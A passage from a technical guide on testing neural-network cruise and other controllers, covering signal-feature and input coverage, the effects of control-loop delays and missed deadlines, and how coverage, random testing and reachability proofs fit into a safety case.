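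They propose to cover the features of each signal instead. A feature is one number that summarises a signal over a whole run. They use ten: the mean, the standard deviation, the peak, several measures of how spiky or lopsided the values are, and the peak instantaneous frequency, which reflects how fast the signal oscillates. For each feature of each signal, the software divides the expected range into $N$ equal bins and checks how many contain a value from at least one run. Coverage is the largest $N$ for which at least 95% of the bins are occupied:

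$$\zeta = \max\{N : \text{share of occupied bins} \geq 0.95\}$$

The figure for the whole system is the average over its signals and features.

Suppose four cruise control runs have peak decelerations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 m/s², in a range from 0 to 8. They fill all four bins of width 2, but four values can fill at most 80% of five bins, which is below the required 95%, so coverage is 4. In general, coverage can't exceed the number of runs divided by 0.95, so this measure depends on suite size even more directly than neuron coverage does.

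A tester could treat neuron outputs as signals too. Dividing each neuron's peaks into bins would show whether the tests have produced both moderate and high outputs, which a single threshold can't show.

### The signal feature experiment

Bartocci and colleagues tested the measure on five Simulink models with ten STL requirements. Two of the models, the competition's steam condenser and magnet, have neural controllers. The team created 219 faulty versions by altering the models' lines and blocks, for example by adding noise to a signal or replacing "less than" with another comparison. A test revealed a fault if the original system met the requirement in that test and the faulty one violated it.

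They generated suites that maximised feature coverage and compared them with eight alternatives: one that spread out the inputs, two that spread out the outputs, two structural coverage settings in a commercial tool, and three falsification methods. They repeated each method 30 times.

The suites with high feature coverage revealed about 26% more faults on average than the best alternative. After 20,000 seconds, 57 of the 219 faults had not been revealed by any of the eight alternatives. These included all ten faults with a replaced comparison, and the feature coverage suites revealed all ten. Focusing on the signals and features that correlated most with robustness helped little further, and no single feature consistently accounted for the results.

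This experiment is some of the best evidence for looking inside a system. Suites that spread out only the inputs or only the outputs found fewer faults, and one of the output methods also used features. But the internal signals came from the Simulink model, and Bartocci and colleagues left neuron coverage out of the comparison.

The poor results for falsification are less convincing. Bartocci and colleagues divided falsification's time budget equally among the faulty versions. If the total was 20,000 seconds, each of the 78 faulty versions of the aircraft model got just over four minutes. The feature coverage search could use its whole budget on the original model and then reuse the suite on every faulty version. In practice, falsification would have more time because a team usually has only one version to test.

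The faults are also a concern because the 60 in the two neural systems resemble wiring mistakes more than the gaps in training data that may cause a neural controller to fail.

### Input signals in time and frequency

Input coverage, which served as a baseline for FalsifAI, can take time into account. A tester can divide the run into time intervals and the input's range into levels, then record which combinations of interval and level the test signals have reached. This would show, for example, whether any test made the lead car drive slowly in the last ten seconds of a run.

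Frequency coverage measures how fast the inputs vary. If the lead car's acceleration stays constant for five seconds at a time, the car can't complete a cycle of speeding up and braking in less than ten seconds. A suite of such signals may reach every acceleration level in every interval and still contain no fast oscillation.

No tool in the 2026 competition made the steam condenser fail. But *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) describes a known failure caused by an input that switches periodically between the two ends of its allowed range. That input inspired the paper's pulse generator, which describes a square wave by its period, width, delay, high value and low value. By varying only these five numbers, a search can try rapid switching, a single step or a constant signal. Searches using the generator found failures in every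 benchmark tested, including the condenser.

Ramezani and colleagues also warn against relying on coverage. Failing inputs tend to cluster, so a suite can cover the input space well and still miss them. They think coverage can help a team decide to continue testing, but generally can't help it decide when to stop.

### Two runs through the same states

The two cruise control runs below pass through the same four combinations of gap and the controlled car's speed in opposite orders. Each action lasts for the following second, and the lead car's speed is its average over that second.

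| Run and time | Gap (m) | Own speed (m/s) | Action (m/s²) | Lead car's speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 s | 30 | 24 | −2 | 19 |
| A, 1 s | 26 | 22 | −2 | 19 |
| A, 2 s | 24 | 20 | −2 | 19 |
| A, 3 s | 24 | 18 | – | – |
| B, 0 s | 24 | 18 | +2 | 19 |
| B, 1 s | 24 | 20 | +2 | 23 |
| B, 2 s | 26 | 22 | +2 | 27 |
| B, 3 s | 30 | 24 | – | – |

In run A, the car brakes behind a slower one. In run B, it speeds up as the lead car pulls away. The smallest recorded gap is 24 metres in both, so both have a robustness of +14 on the plain 10-metre requirement.

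If the tester measures coverage of gap and own speed, run B adds no coverage to a suite that already contains run A. Features of these two signals don't add any either, because the mean, peak and seven other features don't depend on order, and the peak instantaneous frequency stays the same when a signal is reversed.

Several other measures do separate the runs:

- **Action coverage** records braking in one run and acceleration in the other, but run B adds nothing if the suite already contains acceleration elsewhere.
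- **State-action coverage** gains three new pairs from run B, such as acceleration at a gap of 26 metres and a speed of 22 m/s.
- **Transition coverage** of the plant's states gains three new transitions, because run B makes each move in the opposite direction.
- **Temporal coverage** of the car's own speed, with two segments, records "high, low" for run A and "low, high" for run B.
- **Signal feature coverage** separates the runs if it includes the action, whose mean is −2 in run A and +2 in run B.
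- **Input coverage** separates them in both time and frequency, because the lead car's speed is constant in run A and rises in run B.

The neuron measures will probably separate runs A and B too, though that depends on the network. At a gap of 26 metres and a speed of 22 m/s, the controller brakes in run A and accelerates in run B. A feedforward controller can do this only if some other input differs, in this case the lead car's speed. Adding that speed to the plant's state would let state coverage separate the runs as well. A recurrent controller could act differently even if all its inputs were the same, and a tester would then have to look at its hidden state to see why.

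The table compares what each measure needs and how much it captures about order. All of the measures can use recorded runs, but a search to raise coverage requires new runs, usually in a simulator.

| Measure | Needs network internals? | Needs a plant model? | Cost | Sensitivity to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant neuron and top-k | Yes | No | Low | None |
| Timed, differential and monotonic neuron measures | Yes | No | Low | Within a window, for one neuron at a time |
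| Hidden states | Yes, and training data | No | Moderate, as the training data must pass through the network | None |
| Hidden-state transitions | Yes, and training data | No | Moderate to high, as there are many more transitions than states | From one step to the next |
| Step-wise change in memory | Yes, and training data | No | Low | From one step to the next |
| Temporal words | Yes for memory, no for actions | No | Grows exponentially with word length | Across the whole word |
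| State, action and state-action | No | No | Low for a few signals, then rises steeply | None |
| Plant-state score | No | No, but needs a log of the plant's state | Low for one or two quantities, high for many | None |
| Signal features | No, unless neuron outputs are included | Yes, if the signals exist only in the model | High, as the search took about five hours to level off | Almost none |
| Input signals in time | No | No | Low | Captures when the input changes |
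| Input signals in frequency | No | No | Low | Captures how fast the input changes, but not when |

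## Testing what happens when control updates are late or missed

Testers usually compute these coverage measures from simulations in which the controller reads the plant's state and its action takes effect at the same instant. On a real vehicle, the network takes time to run, so the action takes effect later and sometimes isn't ready before the next control step. A controller that passes every test in such a simulation can therefore fail on the road with the same weights and in the same traffic.

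Conventional controllers have the same problem. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) reports that engineers still design many industrial controllers as if computation were instantaneous. This does little harm when the plant changes slowly compared with the computation, but otherwise it can destabilize a stable system.

### Delay, jitter and missed deadlines

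Delay is the time from a sensor reading until the resulting action takes effect. It includes inference, the computation of the network's output. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) also counts the time needed to collect and transmit the reading, and to transmit and carry out the action.

Jitter is the variation in response time. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the longest response time minus the shortest. A deadline miss occurs when the controller's action isn't ready by a set time, usually the start of the next control step.

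Engineers can remove most of the jitter by always waiting until the next step to apply an action, even if it is ready sooner. The delay is then exactly one step, which is easy to simulate, but missed deadlines are harder to deal with.

The smaller cruise controller needs only a few hundred multiplications per step, so inference should take far less than 0.1 seconds. The controller can still be late because other programs use the same computer. Sinha and colleagues timed 50,000 inferences of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, while other programs kept the computer's disk and memory busy. The median was 0.83 milliseconds, but the jitter was 98 milliseconds, so at least one inference took almost a 0.1-second control step. When they moved the entire processing loop onto the graphics chip, jitter stayed below 0.1 milliseconds for all five networks they tested.

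*Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) simulated hardware in which a learned motor controller shared a chip with a large language model. The controller missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory lowered this only to 72%, because the language model's long computations occupied the chip and the controller couldn't interrupt them.

When an action is late, the system needs a fallback, such as holding the last action or outputting zero. It also needs a rule for the unfinished computation. Under "kill", the computer abandons the computation and starts again from a new reading. Under "skip-next", it finishes the computation and skips the next one. Under "queue", it finishes the computation and starts the next one immediately.

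### What two missed steps cost

Suppose a car is 24.5 metres behind a slower one and closing the gap at 10 m/s. If it immediately brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres before the speeds match. The smallest gap is 12 metres, so the run has a robustness of +2 on the 10-metre requirement. If braking starts 0.2 seconds late, which is two missed steps at a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by another 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres, reducing the robustness to zero.

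Weng and Yun (2026), in a paper on balancing speed and accuracy in driving networks, give the general formula for stopping distance:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + vL$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $a$ the deceleration and $L$ the delay. Behind a lead car at constant speed, the same formula gives how much the gap shrinks if $v$ is the closing speed. The distance lost to a delay grows with speed. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds shortens the gap by 4 metres.

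This calculation assumes that the car keeps a constant speed until it brakes. If it was accelerating at 2 m/s² when the misses began, the choice of fallback matters:

| Consecutive misses | Robustness with zero | Robustness with hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −2.6 |

With hold, the car continues to accelerate, so the gap shrinks more and the car then has more speed to lose. But if the two misses come just after the car has started to brake, hold loses no distance because the car keeps braking, while zero releases the brakes for 0.2 seconds and loses almost 2 metres. Which fallback is safer therefore depends on when the misses occur.

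### Limits on misses in consecutive steps

A percentage of missed deadlines says little about safety. If a controller misses 2% of the deadlines in a 500-step run, the ten misses may be seconds apart or may leave the car without a new action for a whole second. Engineers therefore set limits on misses within a stretch of consecutive steps. A common one allows at most $m$ misses in any $n$ consecutive steps:

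$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+n-1} \text{miss}(i) \leq m \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\text{miss}(i)$ is 1 if the controller misses the deadline at step $i$ and 0 otherwise. Systems with such limits are called "weakly hard", because they tolerate some misses but not an arbitrary number.

Another kind of limit restricts only how many misses can occur in a row. The sequence hit, miss, miss, hit, hit, miss, hit, miss, miss, hit meets a limit of two consecutive misses. It also meets a limit of three misses in any five steps, but not a limit of two in any five, because some windows of five steps contain three misses.

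Maggio and colleagues argue that consecutive misses deserve more attention, because misses in industrial products often come from brief overloads, when a controller misses many deadlines close together. Stability results for consecutive misses also apply more widely. If a system remains stable with up to $m$ consecutive misses, it also remains stable with at most $m$ misses in any longer window, because that limit rules out more than $m$ misses in a row.

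Their analysis uses one matrix to describe how the system changes after a hit and another for a miss. It then checks whether every permitted sequence of these changes eventually brings the system back towards its target. They applied it to an electric steering motor and to an invented system that is unstable without control. The table shows how many consecutive misses they could prove safe for stability:

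| Fallback | Unfinished computation | Steering motor | Unstable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Kill | Any number | 1 |
| Zero | Skip-next | 17 | 1 |
| Zero | Queue | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | Kill | 2 | 5 |
| Hold | Skip-next | 1 | 2 |
| Hold | Queue | 0 | 0 |

The steering motor settles by itself when its input is zero, so zero works well as its fallback. The other system drifts away without control, so an old action is usually better than none. Testers therefore can't reuse a limit for a different plant, or for the same plant with a different fallback. The 17 misses also allow for only a short delay, because the motor's sampling period is 10 microseconds and they last 0.17 milliseconds in total.

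Stability isn't enough for a cruise control, since a car can return to a steady gap after coming much too close to the one ahead. The matrix method also requires a linear controller, and a neural network isn't linear. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) proves neural controllers stable under delay, but only near the operating point and for plants with a particular mathematical structure, so testing is still necessary for most neural controllers.

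### The worst pattern may not have the most misses

A limit on misses permits many patterns, and it is risky to test only the one with the most misses. Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026) show this with an experiment in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*. They injected misses into conventional controllers that balanced a physical pendulum, with a control step every 5 milliseconds and 100 runs per setting. Whenever the limit allowed a miss, the controller missed the deadline with a probability of 50% in one condition and 100% in the other.

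When up to seven updates in any ten steps could be missed, and the control input was set to zero at each miss, a standard controller kept the pendulum upright 98% of the time in the first condition and 18% in the second. An older controller with similar settings kept it upright 97% and 96% of the time. The two would have looked equally good in a test that used only the milder first condition.

With hold and a limit of three misses in any five updates, the standard controller did worse when it missed fewer updates. It kept the pendulum upright 23% of the time when misses were random, and 52% when it missed as often as the limit allowed. Seidel and colleagues also designed controllers specifically for this limit, and these kept the pendulum upright at least 99% of the time in both conditions.

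### Experiments with neural controllers

Weng and Yun tested a neural network that drives from camera images in the simulator CARLA. They delayed each new command and held the previous one in the meantime. Each version of the network drove 12 times, on four routes with three levels of traffic. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, every version completed at least 11 of its 12 runs. At 200 milliseconds, none completed more than one, and between 83% and 100% of runs had a collision.

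With so few runs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop from 11 to 1 is far too large to be chance. It is less clear how much of the drop came from the delay, because Weng and Yun also lengthened the control period to match delays of 100 milliseconds or more. At 200 milliseconds, the network chose a new action only a quarter as often as normal.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the network's output controls. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) set a 0.5-second deadline for SimLingo, another driving network, which needs longer than that. The simulated car held its last command whenever a new one was late, and collided on 80–90% of routes. In a separate test, they froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time but kept the network's speed and position readings current. Collisions stayed close to their normal rate.

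They then tested a different network on a real car at up to 4 m/s. This network plans a path, and a separate controller updates the steering every 10 milliseconds to follow it, using the car's current position. The car completed all three trips with an extra delay of 0.5 seconds, all three with 1 second, and neither of the two with 2 seconds. A late path does less harm than a late steering command because the fast controller can still correct the car's position. The cruise controllers in this reference choose the acceleration directly, so they don't have this protection.

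A delay can hurt performance even when every action meets its deadline. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot with a control step of 100 milliseconds normally had a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, including 5 for inference. When the researchers raised inference time to 60 milliseconds, the robot's movements became jerky and its performance fell substantially. If the other delays stayed the same, the total was about 95 milliseconds, still less than one step. Tests should therefore vary the delay within a step as well as the number of missed deadlines.

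### A test procedure

Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, suggest testing the assumptions behind a controller's design as well as its requirements. One such assumption is that running the controller in discrete steps doesn't significantly change its timing. Their experiments leave timing to other work, but the idea is a good starting point. A tester can add a known delay to the controller's computation, which the design assumes is instant, and observe when the system begins to fail.

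Testers should first measure delays on the target hardware with all the other software running, from the sensor reading until the action takes effect. On their vehicle, Huang and colleagues found that one network took 1.03 seconds for inference but 1.50 seconds from camera frame to finished plan. Five of six networks met a 1.2-second deadline on inference time alone, but only three met it over the whole path. For three of five networks, inference times measured in the laboratory differed from those on the vehicle by more than 10%, even though both used the same model of graphics chip.

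The measurements should include busy traffic, when programs that track other cars may need more computing time and the cruise controller is more likely to have to brake. The log should record the delays and the order of met and missed deadlines. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the largest delay in a finite test is not a guaranteed maximum. If none of 50,000 steps misses its deadline, the miss rate is below 0.006% with 95% confidence, but this assumes that misses are independent, which they are not during an overload.

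Next, the tester injects delays and misses into the simulation. At each control step, the test program can proceed as follows:

1. Give the network a current or slightly older sensor reading, depending on the sensor delay.
2. Look up whether this step is a hit or a miss in the chosen pattern.
3. After a hit, apply the new action once the chosen delay has passed.
4. After a miss, apply the same fallback as the real system and treat the unfinished computation by the same rule.
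5. Log the hit or miss and the action that reached the plant.

The simulator has to advance in steps shorter than the control period to represent delays shorter than that period, such as a 30-millisecond delay in a 100-millisecond period. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing learned controllers, estimates readings between stored samples to represent such delays. It can also vary the control period by holding an action for a random number of simulator steps.

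The timing of the misses matters as much as their number. Three misses that have no effect while the car cruises on an empty road can cause a failure at the start of braking. Testing 100 input signals with bursts of one to five misses, and ten starting times for each burst length, takes 5,000 simulations, plus 100 without misses. A falsification search can instead treat the starting time as another variable.

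For each burst length, the tester plots the lowest robustness across all signals and starting times, because an average would hide the few bursts that coincide with braking. If the lowest value first turns negative at three consecutive misses and the hardware has never produced more than one, there is some margin. If the hardware has produced three, the team has to speed up the computation, change the fallback or retrain the network. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes training with randomly varied delays, jitter and lost data. A retrained network is a new controller, so it needs the whole set of tests again.

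The pendulum results show that testing single bursts of misses isn't enough, so the tester should also run random patterns and replay patterns recorded on the hardware. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) presents a search for schedules in which the misses are both long and close together. This search can find more severe patterns than a short recording contains.

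Finally, the tester repeats the most damaging cases on the hardware. The controller's computer can first run the real software while connected to a simulated plant, so a failure harms nobody. The tester can then run a few cases on the vehicle itself, at low speed and with a safety driver, to check whether the simulated delays were realistic.

### Why timed coverage says nothing about timing faults

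In timed top-k coverage, "timed" refers to how long a neuron stays active, not how long the network takes to compute. Suppose two cars run the same network, but one car's computer meets every deadline and the other's misses every third one. Testing both controllers in the same ideal simulation gives the same coverage, say 55%, because the simulation doesn't involve either car's computer. Even a test suite with 100% coverage wouldn't reveal the difference in timing.

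Computing coverage on runs with injected misses doesn't solve the problem, because worse control can itself raise coverage. Late actions can make a car swing between braking and accelerating, which may activate neurons that are inactive in normal driving.

Logs from a real vehicle can also overstate coverage, because neuron outputs reconstructed from logged inputs include steps at which the network never finished. Suppose the reconstructed table shows a neuron in the top 3 for 11 samples in a row, enough to fill a 1-second window. If the computer abandoned the sixth computation, the network produced two separate stretches of five samples, and the neuron should not count as covered. The software must reset the neuron's counter at each missed step, which it can do only if the log marks those steps.

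## What a coverage figure can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, such as "this cruise controller keeps a safe gap in motorway traffic", evidence for the claim, such as test results, and an explanation of why the evidence is enough to support it. A supplier can easily add "our tests reached 90% timed coverage" to the evidence, but it is much harder to explain why that figure supports the claim that the car keeps a safe gap.

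Engineers from conventional software may think they already know the explanation, because structural coverage has had an accepted role there for decades.

### The role of coverage in conventional software

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests execute. The coverage required depends on the harm a failure could do. Level C software needs statement coverage, and level B also needs decision coverage. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has a similar scale and recommends MC/DC most strongly at its highest level.

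MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, explain it with a decision of the form "(A or B) and C". In a car, the rule might be to brake if the gap is short or the car is closing fast, provided that cruise control is on. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Gap short? | Closing fast? | Cruise control on? | Correct result |
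|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Don't brake |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Brake |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the gap, tests 3 and 4 only in the closing speed, and tests 1 and 4 only in the switch. Tests 1 and 2 alone give every condition both values and produce both results. But a faulty program that checked only the gap would pass tests 1 to 3 and fail only test 4.

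When the tests leave code uncovered, the developers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, the code may serve no purpose, or someone may have disabled it deliberately. Each of these problems has a remedy. High coverage shows that the tests written from the requirements left little code unexplained, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct.

### Why the analogy fails for neurons

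When tests miss a branch in hand-written code, a reviewer can usually trace it to a requirement, because somebody wrote that logic for a reason. A neuron's weights are learned, and engineers can't directly trace a learned low-level design to functional needs. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) lists this among the gaps in current certification. If no test keeps neuron 17 in the top 3 for a second, the developers therefore don't know whether they have neglected a requirement, or which one.

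Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, also note the familiar problem that a single test can give a neural network 100% structural coverage. Timed top-k coverage avoids this problem because one run rarely covers everything, but being harder to satisfy does not make it easier to trace to a requirement.

Coverage can change even when the controller's behaviour doesn't. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its output ten times larger without changing its effect on the next layer, so the controller gives the same action for every input. If the worked trace comes from a ReLU layer and neuron D is rescaled this way, D's outputs lie between 1 and 2, the highest in the layer at every sample. A is second for the first three samples and B for the last three, so timed top-2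 coverage rises from 50% to 75%.

Programmers can also rewrite code in ways that change its branch coverage without changing what it does. But a reviewer can read each new branch and decide whether it belongs there, which isn't possible with the rescaled neuron.

Sun and colleagues tried to adapt MC/DC to networks more faithfully. Their closest counterpart, sign-sign coverage, is defined for a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover the pair if both neurons' pre-activation sums change sign from one test to the other, while the sum of every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. This is meant to show that the first neuron affects the second independently.

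Their example shows why this is difficult. Between two tests, the first neuron's output falls from 0.4 to 0 and the sum in the second neuron falls from 0.8 to −14, so the pair counts as covered. But the entire −14 comes from another neuron in the first layer, which has risen from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. If only the first neuron had changed, the sum would have fallen to 0, which doesn't count as a change of sign under their definition. The other neuron could have this effect because a neuron can change a great deal while keeping its sign, whereas a true-or-false condition that keeps its value can't influence the comparison.

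### What standards and regulators ask for

Aviation has the most detailed guidance. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to check that tests cover all the requirements, and to verify that the trained model is stable throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Applicants must also test edge cases, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs. None of these verification objectives sets a target for neuron coverage.

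EASA wants the operational design domain to be covered. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this coverage in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They divide each parameter into ranges and filter out combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. Each remaining combination must then contain at least one test. For a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, filtering removed about 60% of the combinations.

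This is close to the plant-state coverage described earlier. Its advantage over neuron coverage is that an empty combination describes a situation, such as another aircraft 200 feet above with 20 seconds until the closest approach, so an engineer can write the missing test. Stefani and colleagues still call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. One passing test in a combination doesn't show that other tests in the same combination would pass.

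Most of the relevant documents were unfinished or not binding in late 2026:

| Document | Status | Relevance to neural controllers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in 2024 as guidance | Focuses on models trained offline on labelled examples |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Released in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
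| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March 2026 | General requirements, with a second proposal to follow for each area of aviation |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Supervised offline learning only, up to level C |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Technical report from 2020, without requirements | Describes several neuron coverage measures |

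The third issue matters for controllers because engineers often train them by reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. In September, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposed rules, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

ED-324 and ARP6983 are the European and American numbers for one joint standard. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, listed it as a draft in late October. A report on how reinforcement learning would fit the standard is due in June 2027. The limit to level C also weakens the case for copying MC/DC, since conventional software at that level needs only statement coverage.

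The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and a pilot makes the decision. The FAA also wants data to cover the valid range of inputs, which is again coverage of situations.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and includes guidance on building an assurance argument for an AI system. A carmaker could include the sample argument below in its assurance argument. ISO and IEC are also developing the 42119 series on testing AI.

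This guidance sets no requirement for coverage over consecutive executions. The measures in the ISO/IEC technical report concern single inputs or pairs of inputs, and EASA's objectives concern requirements and operating conditions. Stefani and colleagues include the system's previous advisory among their parameters, which captures one step of history but not a pattern lasting a second. A supplier can offer timed coverage as additional evidence, but not as compliance with an accepted target.

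### What failed searches and random runs can show

A falsification search that finds no violation does not by itself prove that none exists. For example, no search in the 2026 competition found the steam condenser's known failure. A search that finds nothing is more persuasive if the same search, with the same budget, has found realistic faults in other versions of the controller, but it still doesn't give a failure rate.

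Random runs can. If a controller fails in a share $p$ of runs, the probability that $n$ independent runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ passes, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A test planned to allow one failure would need 473 runs for the same bound. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or 4.7 years of driving if each run lasts 50 seconds.

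The unit of evidence is the run, because consecutive executions of the network occur in almost the same situation. A supplier with 300 runs of 500 control steps therefore has only 300 independent tests, even though those runs contain 150,000 executions.

The runs must also come from the conditions in which the car will operate, in the proportions in which those conditions occur. Runs chosen by a search don't count towards the 300, even if the search was designed to find failures, because it can concentrate on runs that pass. In the earlier braking example, another 300 runs around the local minimum at second 15 would all have passed. Runs selected to raise neuron coverage don't count either, because nobody knows how the selection changed the chance of failure.

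A team can test rare situations more often if it knows how common they are. Suppose hard braking occurs in 5% of real runs. If 300 random runs with hard braking all pass, the failure rate in that situation is below about 1%, so hard braking adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The team still needs a separate bound for the other 95% of runs.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model may perform in operation than it did in development. A classical version depends on the model's complexity $d$ (its VC dimension), the number of training examples $N$, and the accepted probability $\delta$ that the bound fails:

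$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

With $d$ = 400, 10,000 examples and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound is 0.40, so a controller with an error rate of 1% in development could have one of 41% in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.02 would take about 10 million examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests bounds from a separate test set instead. The calculation with 300 runs gives a bound of this second kind, which doesn't depend on the size of the network.

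### What reachability analysis can prove

Testing examines one run at a time, while reachability analysis covers a set of possible runs at once. It starts with ranges for the initial state, bounds the actions the network could output for any state in those ranges, and computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach by the next control step. It then repeats these calculations from the new set.

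If the gap is between 25 and 27 metres and the closing speed is between 8 and 10 m/s, then after 0.1 seconds, ignoring any braking, the gap is between 24.0 and 26.2 metres. The range has widened from 2 metres to 2.2, and it can keep widening at later steps. The computed set is deliberately too large so that it includes every possible state. If it never includes an unsafe state, the requirement holds for every run that starts in the initial ranges. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overestimate may have added that state.

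The ARCH-COMP competition has a separate category for proofs about neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools fared on 12 benchmarks. For ten of these, at least one tool proved the requirement or found a violation, though on an aircraft benchmark the tools simplified how the pilot responds. Here are five of the 12:

| System | Hidden layers | Length of run | Result |
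|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved by all four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor drone | 3 of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved by one tool in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | Proved by at least two tools for each of two controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | – | 10 s, 500 steps | Proved by one tool, only for initial ranges 40% as wide |
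| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | No proof for the full initial ranges |

The cruise control result is impressive because it covers every starting state in a range, which no number of test runs could do. But it applies to one manoeuvre, in which the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, at a slightly higher speed, and then brakes with a fixed command. A lead car that brakes, accelerates and brakes again would need another proof. So would a 50-second run, which has 500 control steps, as many as the pole benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps made that benchmark hard, because such steps can make the overestimate grow.

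No network in the category had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The cruise controllers described here fit within those limits, so run length and the variety of traffic are probably bigger obstacles for them than network size. Progress has been slow. The category used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed, although one tool became much faster.

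The choice of training method can make a controller easier to verify. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size whose training accounted for uncertainty in the robot's state. A team that plans to use reachability analysis should therefore plan for it before training the controller.

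A proof also holds only for the model it uses. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found that the same weights violate the requirement. The proofs may also not apply to a real computer that misses control updates.

### A sample argument that uses timed coverage

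A more modest but legitimate use of coverage is to look for situations that the engineers forgot. The fragment below shows this use for the cruise controller whose first 100 runs covered 22 of 40 neurons. The controller and all its figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The scenario list for version 12 includes the missing situations that engineers identified through a search guided by timed coverage. |
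| Argument | The engineers wrote the list from experience and may have overlooked something. A run that keeps a neuron in the top 3 for a full second for the first time may contain a new situation, so they review every such run. |
| Evidence | The search found six runs that covered nine more neurons. Four were variants of listed scenarios. In one of the others, the lead car braked again while the following car was still recovering. In the last, a second car cut in during braking. The engineers added both situations to the list, and the controller passed 50 new tests of each. |
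| Limits | Of the nine neurons still uncovered, three can be proved always to output 0. The engineers can't explain the other six. |

The two situations are the useful evidence here. The coverage figure rose from 55% to 78%, but the argument would be just as good if the figure had risen from 30% to 53%. The fragment includes no claim that the controller is safe or that the list is now complete.

Other parts of the safety case have to support the claim about safe gaps. One part could use 300 random runs to bound the failure rate in ordinary traffic, and another could use reachability analysis for a specific braking manoeuvre. Neither depends on the coverage fragment. If the safety claim would lack sufficient support without that fragment, the supplier is relying on coverage to show more than it can.

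An assessor could put these questions to the supplier:

- **Did you fix k, the duration and the tie rule before the search?** Otherwise, the supplier could have chosen settings that made the original list look nearly complete.
- **Who reviewed the six runs, and how did they decide what counted as new?** Someone who calls every run a variant of a listed scenario will never find an omission.
- **Would a simpler search have found the same two situations?** If spreading out the lead car's behaviour is enough to find them, the neuron outputs have added nothing.
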